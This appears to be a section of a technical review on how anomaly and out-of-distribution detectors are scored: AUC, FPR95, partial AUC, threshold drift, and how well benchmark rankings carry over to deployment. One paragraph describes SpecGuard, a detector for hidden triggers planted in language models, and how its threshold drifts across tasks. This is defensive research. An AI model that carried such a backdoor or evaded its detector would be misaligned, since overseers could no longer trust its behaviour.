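Deng reports a milder case, in which a nearest-neighbour detector with DINOv2 features had an AUC of 0.974 on one kind of factory image, but its alarm caught 70.7 percent of small point defects at an FPR of 6.8 percent. Over three random splits, the AUC varied by about 0.006, while the share of defects caught ranged from 45.5 to 87.9 percent. Part of the gap between the AUC and the detection rate may arise because the AUC covers all kinds of defect, while the detection rate covers only 33 images with point defects. In a single run, EfficientAD had almost the same AUC, 0.978,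 and caught 97.0 percent of the same defects at a higher FPR of 8.5 percent.

*RankShift* (2026), which looks for unusual activity in system logs, reports a more extreme case. On logs from a supercomputer called Thunderbird, the method had an AUC of 0.983 but detected only 21.3 percent of anomalies at an FPR of 4.6 percent. On another set of logs, BGL, the AUC was only 0.699, yet the method detected 76.0 percent at an FPR of 3.8 percent. The paper attributes this to AUC and a detection rate at one threshold measuring different properties. That can't be the full explanation, because both AUCs are outside the range their detection rates allow. A single ROC curve through the Thunderbird point has an area of at most 0.964, and one through the BGL point has an area of at least 0.731. The detection rates are averages over five random splits, and at least for BGL they probably come from different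 test samples than the AUC, so the contrast is weaker evidence than it first appears.

### FPR95 and its two definitions

Many papers report FPR95 next to the AUC. With anomalies as the positive case, FPR95 is the share of normal images that trigger a false alarm (the FPR) when the threshold is set to catch 95 percent of the anomalies (a TPR of 95 percent). A lower FPR95 is better.

In a multi-class test, Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to predict rotations as well as classes, and compared it with the simple confidence score. With CIFAR-100 images as anomalies, the AUC rose from 87.2 to 90.9, but FPR95, the percentage of normal images flagged when 95 percent of anomalies are caught, only fell from 45.9 to 44.9. The new detector is clearly better by AUC, but at this detection rate it would still flag almost half of the normal images, hardly fewer than the confidence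 score.

This is because the FPR95 threshold depends on the 5 percent of anomalies with the lowest scores. A detector can rank most anomalies much higher without ranking these few any higher. The AUPR in the same test rose from 54.1 to 67.7, which suggests that much of the improvement was among the images with the highest scores. That would help an operator who can tolerate few false alarms, so FPR95 probably understates the practical gain in this case. AUC and FPR95 can also improve together. With house numbers as anomalies, the AUC rose from 91.9 to 98.9 and FPR95 fell from 25.7 to 2.7.

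Papers differ on which class counts as positive when they report FPR95. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021), *What Information Matters?* (2026) and Lu and Yan count anomalies as positive, as above. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts normal inputs as positive, and Hahn and colleagues describe the measure in the same way. With normal inputs as positive, FPR95 is the share of anomalies that pass as normal when the detector accepts 95 percent of normal inputs, which in the terms used here is 1 − TPR at an FPR of 5 percent.

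If the scores of normal examples and anomalies form two bell curves with equal spread, both definitions give the same number, about 25 percent at an AUC of 0.95. If the anomaly scores have twice the spread at the same AUC, the first definition gives 35 percent and the second 15 percent. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) warns that figures published under the two definitions measure different things, and that some papers don't say which class they count as positive.

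The second definition is closer to what an operator can do, because it sets the threshold from normal images alone. The first needs labelled anomalies and sets a separate threshold for each collection of them, whereas a deployed detector has to use one threshold for everything it receives.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues show how much this matters with ODIN, the detector that works on a classifier's outputs. They took a ready-made CIFAR-10 classifier and kept the threshold the same for three sources of anomalies. One threshold came from normal images, for an FPR of 5 percent. The other came from CIFAR-100 images used as practice anomalies, at the point where false alarms and misses were equally common, and it led to an FPR of 19.6 percent:

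| ODIN | Small ImageNet photographs | Scenes | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 99.1 | 97.9 | 89.9 |
| Anomalies missed at 5% FPR | 4.3% | 11.4% | 50.9% |
| Anomalies missed at 19.6% FPR | 0.5% | 1.9% | 17.0% |

A detector with an AUC of 89.9 still missed half of the house numbers at a false positive rate of 5 percent. Reducing the misses to 17 percent meant accepting almost four times as many false alarms.

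### The case for precision

Ahmed and Courville leave the AUC out of their results altogether. They argue that when anomalies are rare and finding them is the main aim, precision matters more than the FPR. The AUC doesn't change with the share of anomalies, so it can look good even when most flags are false, as in the example with 999 false alarms. They report average precision instead:

$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_k \mathrm{precision}_k\,\big(\mathrm{TPR}_k - \mathrm{TPR}_{k-1}\big)$$

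where k runs over the thresholds from strictest to most lenient. Each increase in the TPR counts in proportion to the precision at that point, so false alarms with very high scores lower the result most.

The argument is sound for an application with a known base rate, but on a benchmark the test set fixes the base rate. In Ahmed and Courville's leave-one-class-out tests on CIFAR-10, it is 10 percent. With that base rate, the detector in the worked example has a precision of 85 percent at an FPR of 1 percent, compared with 5 percent when one input in 1,000 is an anomaly. To recalculate precision for another base rate, a researcher needs the TPR, the FPR and that base rate.

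The AUC is usually defended on the grounds that it does not depend on class balance. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* calls this property desirable, and Mittag and colleagues keep the AUC as their main measure for the same reason, with AUPR as their second. *What Information Matters?* objects that the AUC can be too optimistic when anomalies are rare, though it reports the AUC alongside AUPR and FPR95.

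The costs of mistakes are just as important as the base rate. If π is the base rate, the average cost per input at a given threshold is

$$\pi\, c_{\mathrm{miss}}\,(1-\mathrm{TPR}) + (1-\pi)\, c_{\mathrm{false}}\,\mathrm{FPR}$$

where c_miss is the cost of missing an anomaly and c_false is the cost of a false alarm. Here are the cheapest thresholds for the detector with an AUC of 0.95 when one input in 1,000 is an anomaly:

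| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Best FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.08% | 21% |
| 100 times | 1.6% | 57% |
| 1,000 times | 12% | 88% |

A benchmark that reports the TPR at a single FPR therefore suits only some users. CIFAR-10 comes with no relative weights for false alarms and missed anomalies, so the AUC is a reasonable way to compare detectors on it.

But uncertainty about costs doesn't justify giving every FPR the same weight. Half of the AUC's average comes from FPRs above 50 percent, where the detector would flag most normal images. Partial AUC addresses this by covering only FPRs up to a limit α:

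$$\mathrm{pAUC}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} \mathrm{TPR}\; d(\mathrm{FPR})$$

The partial AUC up to an FPR limit of α, divided by α, is the average TPR over the FPRs that an operator might accept. For the detector in the example, this average is about 0.60 with a limit of 5 percent. It is also the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random image from the highest-scoring 5 percent of normal images.

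Partial AUC needs no base rate, but someone must choose the limit, and the result depends on few normal images. With a limit of 1 percent, a CIFAR-10 task would use only the ten normal images with the highest scores, and one mislabelled image could change the result noticeably.

### A metric for the gap between scores

Two detectors can both have an AUC of 1, by ranking every anomaly above every normal image, and still differ in how easy it is to set their thresholds. One might have a wide gap between the scores of normal images and anomalies, and the other almost none. The second will misclassify some images if its threshold is slightly off.

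Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC) to capture this difference. The metric requires scores between 0 and 1. They plot the FPR and the share of missed anomalies against the threshold, and average the areas under the two curves. The AUTC is 0 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for one that doesn't separate the groups.

The areas have a simple meaning. The area under the FPR curve is the average score of the normal images, and the area under the other curve is 1 minus the average score of the anomalies. With Ā and N̄ for the average anomaly and normal scores,

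$$\mathrm{AUTC} = \frac{1 - (\bar{A} - \bar{N})}{2}$$

So the metric measures only the distance between two averages. It doesn't account for how much the scores overlap, and it depends on their scale. In the seven-image example used earlier to explain the AUC, the anomalies average 0.575 and the normal images 0.333, which gives an AUTC of 0.38. Halving all scores raises the AUTC to 0.44, even though halving the threshold too would flag the same images. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that the metric is sensitive to such transformations and recommend reporting it alongside the FPR and the miss rate at a fixed threshold.

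Their own results show that AUTC, where lower is better, can favour the wrong detector. They compared ODIN with SNGP, a network that also uses distance from its training data. On the small ImageNet photographs, SNGP had the better AUTC, 26.4 versus 33.6, but at an FPR of 5 percent it missed 14.1 percent of the anomalies, while ODIN missed 4.3 percent. The AUC ranking was correct, with 99.1 for ODIN and 97.4 for SNGP. AUTC therefore isn't a reliable way to find the detector that misses fewer anomalies at a given FPR, although a wide gap between normal and anomalous scores is useful in practice.

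### How well the metrics agree

Recent comparisons suggest that the choice of metric often changes which detector ranks first, though it rarely changes which detectors are good. Lu and Yan ranked 21 detectors of unusual graphs by AUC, AUPR and FPR95. When they selected each detector's checkpoint using only normal validation data, SIGNET, CVTGAD and OCGTL were the top three on every metric. SIGNET and CVTGAD led on AUC, and OCGTL led on AUPR and FPR95. Their statistical tests could not distinguish individual detectors on nine datasets, so the order within the top three may not mean much.

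The absolute values are less reassuring than the agreement. SIGNET, one of the best-performing methods, had an average FPR95 of 71.2, which means that detecting 95 percent of the unusual graphs would require flagging, on average, about 71 percent of the normal ones.

Deng's figures follow a similar pattern. For each of the three kinds of factory image, the three main detectors rank in the same order by AUC and by detection rate at the threshold. But on one kind of image, two detectors with AUCs of 0.860 and 0.802 caught 35.0 and 8.9 percent of the point defects, respectively. In these tests, the AUC was good enough for choosing a detector but a poor guide to how many defects that detector would catch.

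AUC is still usually the main metric reported. *AnomalyClaw* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of twelve domains, including factory parts, brain scans and road scenes, and scores all of them by AUC.

### Thresholds that drift

A threshold also depends on normal data staying the same. In the worked example, suppose a new camera raises every score by half a standard deviation. Anomalies and normal images keep their order, so the AUC is still 0.95. But the FPR at the old threshold rises from 1 to 3.4 percent, and the number of false alarms rises from 999 to about 3,400. If the camera instead lowers every score by the same amount, false alarms drop to about 235, but the TPR also drops, from 50 to 31 percent.

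*SpecGuard* (2026) measured this kind of drift in a detector for hidden triggers planted in language models. The detector measures how often a model accepts text proposed by a smaller model, since a trigger lowers the acceptance rate. But the rate also varies among harmless requests, from an average of 0.83 on school mathematics problems to 0.68 on news summaries, so a threshold set on the mathematics problems could flag many ordinary summaries. The detector still separated triggered from harmless requests within the news summaries, with an AUC of 0.874, so the main problem was setting the threshold.

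*Benchmarking Anomaly Detection Across Heterogeneous Cloud Telemetry Datasets* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about monitoring data from cloud computing. When the data drifted, detectors with fixed thresholds raised either too many false alarms or almost no alarms at all. The study's scoring system penalises false alarms heavily, which may exaggerate the damage from drift.

Deng's guarantee does not apply here because it assumes that future normal images come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Deng recommends considering recalibration after any change to the camera, lighting, tools, material or production process, or when the scores of normal images begin to shift. Recalibration requires new normal images, and there may be very few right after a change.

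*SPARC* (2026) adapts industrial detectors with only two to eight images from the new conditions. The images need not all be normal. When three of eight were anomalies, the average AUC across the affected detectors still rose by 4.4 points, and with four it rose by 1.3. But these gains are in ranking, so the operator would still need a new threshold. By Deng's formula, even with eight normal images, the lowest upper limit on the FPR that the operator could claim with 95 percent confidence is 31 percent.

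## Whether benchmark scores carry over to deployment

Even with a carefully chosen threshold, a detector can fail if the images it receives in deployment differ from those in the benchmark. A deployed classifier usually distinguishes many classes, the camera and lighting change, anomalies may be subtle, and an attacker may choose some of the inputs. No published study appears to have compared a detector's one-versus-rest AUC with its performance in deployment. Most of the available evidence comes from harder benchmarks that each imitate one of these conditions.

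### Many known classes

A one-versus-rest detector learns a single class, while the moth classifier for Central America covers 636 species. In *CA2*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) measured how detection changes as the normal data become more varied. They trained detectors on unlabelled photographs from 2 to 1,024 classes and tested them all on the same anomalies, which were 64 kinds of object outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

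All the detectors started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. The nearest-neighbour detector used the network's features unchanged. PANDA pulled the features of all normal images towards one centre, and CA2, the paper's own method, pulled each image's features towards the average features of its five nearest neighbours.

| Normal classes | Nearest neighbour, AUC | Nearest neighbour, anomalies missed at 5% FPR | PANDA, AUC | CA2, AUC |
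|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4 | 4.4% | 97.5 | 97.9 |
| 16 | 94.2 | 37.7% | 94.3 | 95.3 |
| 128 | 85.6 | 64.2% | 85.7 | 87.9 |
| 1,024 | 75.6 | 81.0% | 75.3 | 78.6 |

Performance probably declines because more normal classes fill more of the feature space, so an anomaly is more likely to land near one of them. The decline occurred even in a detector trained with CIFAR-100 images as outliers, which missed only 0.5 percent of the anomalies with two normal classes but 83.0 percent with 1,024.

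A method's benefit can also disappear when there are many normal classes. PANDA adds 3.7 points to the nearest-neighbour AUC on one-versus-rest CIFAR-10, but subtracts 0.3 with 1,024 normal classes. It uses a single centre, which suits a single class. Even these results overstate PANDA's performance, because Zhang and colleagues report the best AUC that it and other rival methods reached during training. With many classes, PANDA improves slightly at first and then gets worse quickly.

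Most deployed classifiers have labels for their known classes, which a detector can use. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, an updated version of the OpenOOD toolkit, compared about 40 methods on classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They split the anomalies into a "near" group, which is harder to detect, and a "far" group. For the CIFAR classifiers, the near group contains photographs of other objects, and the far group contains digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. Here are the AUCs for five of the methods:

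| Detector | CIFAR-10, near / far | CIFAR-100, near / far | ImageNet, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.0 / 90.7 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6 / 93.0 | 80.2 / 82.4 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
| Rotation prediction | 92.7 / 96.6 | 76.4 / 88.4 | 76.5 / 90.0 |
| CSI | 89.5 / 92.0 | 71.5 / 66.3 | – |
| ASH | 75.3 / 78.5 | 78.2 / 80.6 | 78.2 / 95.7 |

CSI is the best of the one-versus-rest detectors that learn from normal images alone. With ten known classes, it is slightly better than the plain confidence score. With 100 classes, it is about 9 points worse on near anomalies and 11 points worse on far ones. This may be partly because its classifier is weaker, with 61.6 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100 compared with 77.3 percent for the standard classifier.

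ASH removes most of the activations in a late layer of the network before computing its score. Among the 20 methods that work on a finished classifier, it ranks 16th on near anomalies for CIFAR-10 and first for ImageNet. The nearest-neighbour detector falls from first on CIFAR-10 to 15th on ImageNet. Across the 19 methods with both results, the rank correlation between the two tests is 0.28, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

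Besides having a different number of classes, the ImageNet test uses a larger network and larger images. The type of network also matters. ASH did much worse when Zhang and colleagues ran it on two transformer networks with the same known classes and anomalies. So a ranking may fail to carry over simply because the deployed classifier has a different design.

### Anomalies from other sources

The source of the anomalies can matter as much as the number of known classes. In *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025), Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues tested eight detectors on classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They repeated each experiment 100 times with different splits of the data, so chance has little effect on the averages. The table includes two of the detectors. MDS measures the distance from an image's features to the nearest class average, and Relation compares an image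 with the training images through a graph of similarities.

| Known classes | Anomalies | Average AUC of eight detectors | MDS | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 photographs | 89.5 | 95.1 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 91.9 | 97.4 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 97.7 | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 67.5 | 82.2 | 63.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 67.1 | 68.6 | 76.1 |
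| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 87.7 | 95.2 | 92.7 |

For the CIFAR-100 classifier, handwritten digits were as hard to detect as CIFAR-10 photographs, although digits look nothing like photographs of animals or vehicles and researchers usually treat them as an easy case. MDS ranks first on the CIFAR-10 photographs and the textures but fourth on the digits, catching only 19 percent of them at an FPR of 5 percent. Testing it only on photographs and textures would not have revealed this weakness.

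All of these classifiers started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, whereas those in *OpenOOD v1.5* learned CIFAR-100 from scratch. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, MDS was one of the worst methods on near anomalies, with an AUC of 58.7. With the pretrained network, it averaged 84.1 on the same two collections of anomalies, while the nearest-neighbour detector fell from 80.2 to 75.1. The two studies differ in other ways, but the difference in features probably explains much of the reversal. One of the two collections is Tiny ImageNet, whose classes the pretrained network had already learned to recognise.

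Urrea-Castaño and colleagues also continued training each classifier with outliers from other classes of the same anomaly dataset. For the digits, they trained with some digits and tested on the rest. All eight detectors then scored above 97 on the digits when they used the CIFAR-100 classifier. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the average rose only from 67.5 to 70.4, and MDS fell from 82.2 to 76.4.

Detectors probably get near-perfect scores on digits because they recognise the dataset, the effect that Lee and Kang measured when they fitted detectors to part of an anomaly collection. Deployed detectors rarely have this advantage, because it requires examples from the same source that will later produce the anomalies.

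### Subtle anomalies

In *CA2*, Zhang and colleagues also tested the subtle variations that Ahmed and Courville found missing from one-versus-rest benchmarks. The normal and anomalous images showed animals from the same broad category but different finer classes.

One of the detectors was MSCL, which adapts a pretrained network with a form of contrastive learning. It raised the AUC from 95.8 to 97.2 on one-versus-rest CIFAR-10 and from 78.6 to 79.8 on the finer animal classes. The two gains are nearly equal in points, but the first removed a third of the remaining ranking errors and the second only about 6 percent. MSCL is a point ahead of PANDA on CIFAR-10, where PANDA scores 96.2, but 4.8 points behind it on the finer classes.

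Zhang and colleagues attribute this to MSCL pushing normal images apart. CIFAR-10's birds include many species, so spreading them out does little harm. When the normal class is narrow, the same push can separate images that belong together. This explanation is plausible, but the two tests also differed in other ways. The CIFAR-10 test used a larger network than the animal test, and it scaled MSCL's features to equal length, which by itself raised the nearest-neighbour AUC from 92.5 to 95.8.

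The reversal is much larger on factory defects. *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Mirzaei, Nafez et al., 2025) lists results for the same detectors on CIFAR-10 and on MVTec-AD, the collection of factory images. CSI scores 94.3 on CIFAR-10 and 63.8 on MVTec-AD. PatchCore, which compares small patches of an image with stored patches from normal images, scores 68.3 on CIFAR-10 and 99.1 on MVTec-AD.

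The two tests require different abilities. A detector that has learned the overall appearance of screws may classify a scratched screw as normal, because the scratch barely changes that appearance. PatchCore can find the scratch because no normal patch looks like it. On CIFAR-10, the patches of one dog photograph may differ from those of another almost as much as from those of a cat. An engineer who chose a detector for a production line by its CIFAR-10 score would therefore have rejected PatchCore, one of the best candidates.

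Fine distinctions can also cause false alarms. Urrea-Castaño and colleagues describe a model that learns "dog" from cocker spaniels and labradors. It may flag a shih tzu as unknown, although the operator wants the model to accept it as a dog. In a CIFAR-10 task, the training and test images come from the same collection, so unfamiliar varieties of the normal class are rare.

### Harmless changes in appearance

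A deployed camera also produces images of familiar things that look different, for example because of fog or a dirty lens. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether detectors flag such images. They added three sets of pictures to the normal test images for the ImageNet classifier: photographs with artificial faults such as blur, pictures in other styles, and photographs from a later collection. All show known classes, so a detector that responds only to semantic shift should accept them.

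The AUC on near anomalies fell by more than ten points for most detectors. The table gives the figures for four of them. GradNorm measures how much an image would change the network's last layer, SHE compares an image with a stored pattern for each class, and MOS arranges the classes into broader groups during training.

| Detector | AUC, ordinary normal images | AUC, altered images added | Implied AUC, altered images alone |
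|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 76.0 | 60.8 | 47 |
| GradNorm | 73.0 | 62.7 | 53 |
| SHE | 73.8 | 61.2 | 50 |
| MOS | 72.9 | 66.2 | 60 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. The test has 45,000 ordinary normal images and about 50,000 altered ones, and its AUC is the average of the AUCs for the two groups, weighted by their size. For the confidence score, the AUC against altered images alone must be about 47, which means that an altered picture of a known object scored as more anomalous than a picture of an unknown one slightly more than half the time.

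Training the classifier with AugMix, which mixes several altered copies of each photograph, raised SHE's AUC in the full test from 61.2 to 69.7. SHE's AUC on far anomalies stayed at about 83.

One-versus-rest tests can't show whether a detector will wrongly flag normal images when imaging conditions change, because the normal test images come from the same source as the training images. A high AUC on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't indicate how many familiar animals a wildlife detector will flag when the camera switches to infrared at night.

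### Inputs chosen by an attacker

Mirzaei and colleagues measured how well detectors rank images that an attacker has altered slightly. These are the AUCs for five of them:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 under attack | Factory defects | Factory defects under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformaly | 98.3 | 3.7 | 88.5 | 2.2 |
| CSI | 94.3 | 10.6 | 63.8 | 4.6 |
| ZARND | 89.7 | 56.0 | 71.6 | 30.1 |
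| COBRA | 83.7 | 62.3 | 89.1 | 75.1 |
| PatchCore | 68.3 | 3.9 | 99.1 | 7.2 |

Transformaly had an AUC of 98.3 on unaltered images, but under attack it gave the normal image a higher anomaly score than the anomalous one in about 96 of every 100 pairs. Across the ten detectors that the paper tested on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between the results with and without an attack is −0.03, so the ordinary benchmark does not predict how well a detector resists attack.

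ZARND and COBRA, the paper's own detector, both include attacked images in their training. COBRA heavily distorts normal images to make artificial anomalies, then learns to separate the two groups while an attack alters both. Including attacked images lowers the score on unaltered ones. When Mirzaei and colleagues trained COBRA without attacks, its average AUC on unaltered images rose from 84.1 to 90.7.

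The attack figures are for a very powerful attacker, who could alter the normal images as well as the anomalies. Someone trying to get one anomaly past a detector may control only that image. An attacker also needs to know a lot about the detector to do this much damage. An attack without access to COBRA's internals lowered its CIFAR-10 AUC only from 83.7 to 81.8, though the paper doesn't report this test for the undefended detectors in the table.

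COBRA's own resistance to attack may be overstated. Under attack, its AUC rises from 60.7 to 84.9 on pictures of carpets and from 92.8 to 96.4 on MNIST. An attacker could have kept the AUC lower by leaving the images unchanged, so either these figures contain errors or the attack was far from the strongest possible.

AUC scores under adversarial attack matter when people may alter inputs to evade the detector, as when it screens uploads for a security team. A station that monitors moths can probably ignore those scores, because moths don't try to evade a classifier.

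### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Some operators want an alarm mainly to catch images that the classifier gets wrong. Paplhám and colleagues argue that OOD tests don't measure this. For an input x, let T(x) be the expected loss from the classifier's answer and A(x) the expected loss from the best possible answer. A(x) is above zero when the image is ambiguous. The difference is the regret, the part of the loss that a better classifier could avoid:

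$$E(x) = T(x) - A(x)$$

Suppose 60 of 100 people label a blurred photograph as a cat and 40 label it as a dog, and an answer has a loss of 1 whenever it disagrees with a person's label. "Cat" is the best answer, with an expected loss of 0.4, so a classifier that gives it has a regret of 0. A classifier that answers "dog" has an expected loss of 0.6, which is 0.2 more than the best answer's, so its regret is 0.2. These numbers don't depend on how unusual the photograph is.

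Paplhám and colleagues then consider an operator who wants the classifier to answer as many inputs as possible, while its average loss and average regret stay below set limits. They prove that the best rule is to reject an input when

$$(1-\lambda)\,A(x) + \lambda\,E(x) > \tau$$

for some threshold τ and some λ between 1/2 and 1. At λ = 1/2, both parts count equally, so the rule rejects the inputs with the highest total loss. At λ = 1, only the regret counts. The rule contains no term for how common an input is among anomalies, while the best score for an OOD test depends on exactly that. The mathematics therefore gives a reason for the weak agreement they found between methods' rankings on the two tasks.

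The argument is convincing for images whose correct label is on the classifier's list, but less so for new kinds of object. Every answer that a moth classifier gives for an undescribed species is wrong, so recognizing such a moth as unfamiliar also identifies a misclassification. The experiments don't cover this case, because the regret comes from comparing the classifier with people who chose among its known classes.

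The altered ImageNet pictures are in between. The classifier's accuracy was 76.2 percent on the ordinary test images and 54.4 percent once the altered ones were included, which implies about 35 percent on the altered ones alone. A detector that rejected all the altered images would discard many correct answers, but about two thirds of the discarded answers would be wrong. So a flag that counts as a false alarm in the OpenOOD test can still help someone who wants to catch the classifier's errors.

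An alarm for errors needs its own test. Researchers can let the classifier answer only the share κ of images with the lowest anomaly scores and measure its average loss R(κ) on them. Repeating this for every share gives the risk-coverage curve, whose area is

$$\mathrm{AuRC} = \int_0^1 R(\kappa)\,d\kappa$$

A lower area is better. The test can include new kinds of object by counting every answer about them as an error. But the area also falls when the classifier improves, so a fair comparison of two detectors must use the same classifier or correct for the difference.

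### Evidence from real inputs

There is little field evidence for image detectors. Hahn and colleagues studied a practical use, arc welding, but their inputs were current and voltage measurements, so the study can't show whether a ranking on photographs carries over to deployment. In his factory tests, Deng fixed the threshold in advance, as an operator would, and the AUC was a poor predictor of how many defects a detector caught.

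The moth test on Barro Colorado Island comes closest to a field check of an image benchmark. Success on the local stand-ins tended to carry over to the unfamiliar species. But experts had chosen those stand-ins to resemble undescribed local moths, and the classifier had been trained on hundreds of species, so the result is little evidence of whether a CIFAR-10 score would have predicted success on the unfamiliar species.

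The AUCs that Mirzaei and colleagues publish allow a rough substitute for the missing study. They cover up to ten detectors on CIFAR-10 and on datasets closer to practical uses, all without an attack. The rank correlations with the one-versus-rest CIFAR-10 results work out as follows:

| Test compared with CIFAR-10 | Detectors | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes, one-versus-rest | 10 | 0.90 |
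| Street scenes (Cityscapes) | 10 | 0.78 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC 2018) | 10 | 0.75 |
| Defects on artificial surfaces (DAGM) | 10 | 0.64 |
| Factory products (VisA) | 10 | 0.58 |
| Factory products (MVTec-AD) | 7 | 0.36 |
| House-number digits, one-versus-rest (SVHN) | 10 | 0.15 |

The ranking of methods carries over well to other everyday objects, fairly well to street scenes and skin lesions, and poorly to the factory defects in MVTec-AD. It can differ even between two one-versus-rest tests. Transformaly, which adapts a pretrained network, leads on CIFAR-10 with an AUC of 98.3 but scores 56.9 on house numbers, where CSI scores 96.8.

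With only ten detectors, each correlation is uncertain, and the middle values are probably too high. Three detectors score below 60 on CIFAR-10 and also do badly on most of the other datasets. Excluding them lowers the correlation to 0.68 for street scenes, 0.46 for skin lesions and 0.32 for VisA. CIFAR-10 scores seem more useful for identifying poor detectors than for ranking good ones.

The level of the scores doesn't carry over either. Transformaly is the best of the ten on both CIFAR-10 and skin lesions, but its AUC falls to 86.6 on skin lesions. Even these image collections are curated, with labels and a fixed mix of anomalies that a clinic or a moving car does not provide.

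Nobody seems to have run the direct test, perhaps partly because labelling enough images is expensive. Counting the anomalies that a detector misses requires checking the images it did not flag. If one image in 1,000 is an anomaly, finding 100 anomalies requires labelling about 100,000 images from the same working camera. Even then, a few weeks of different weather might change the result.
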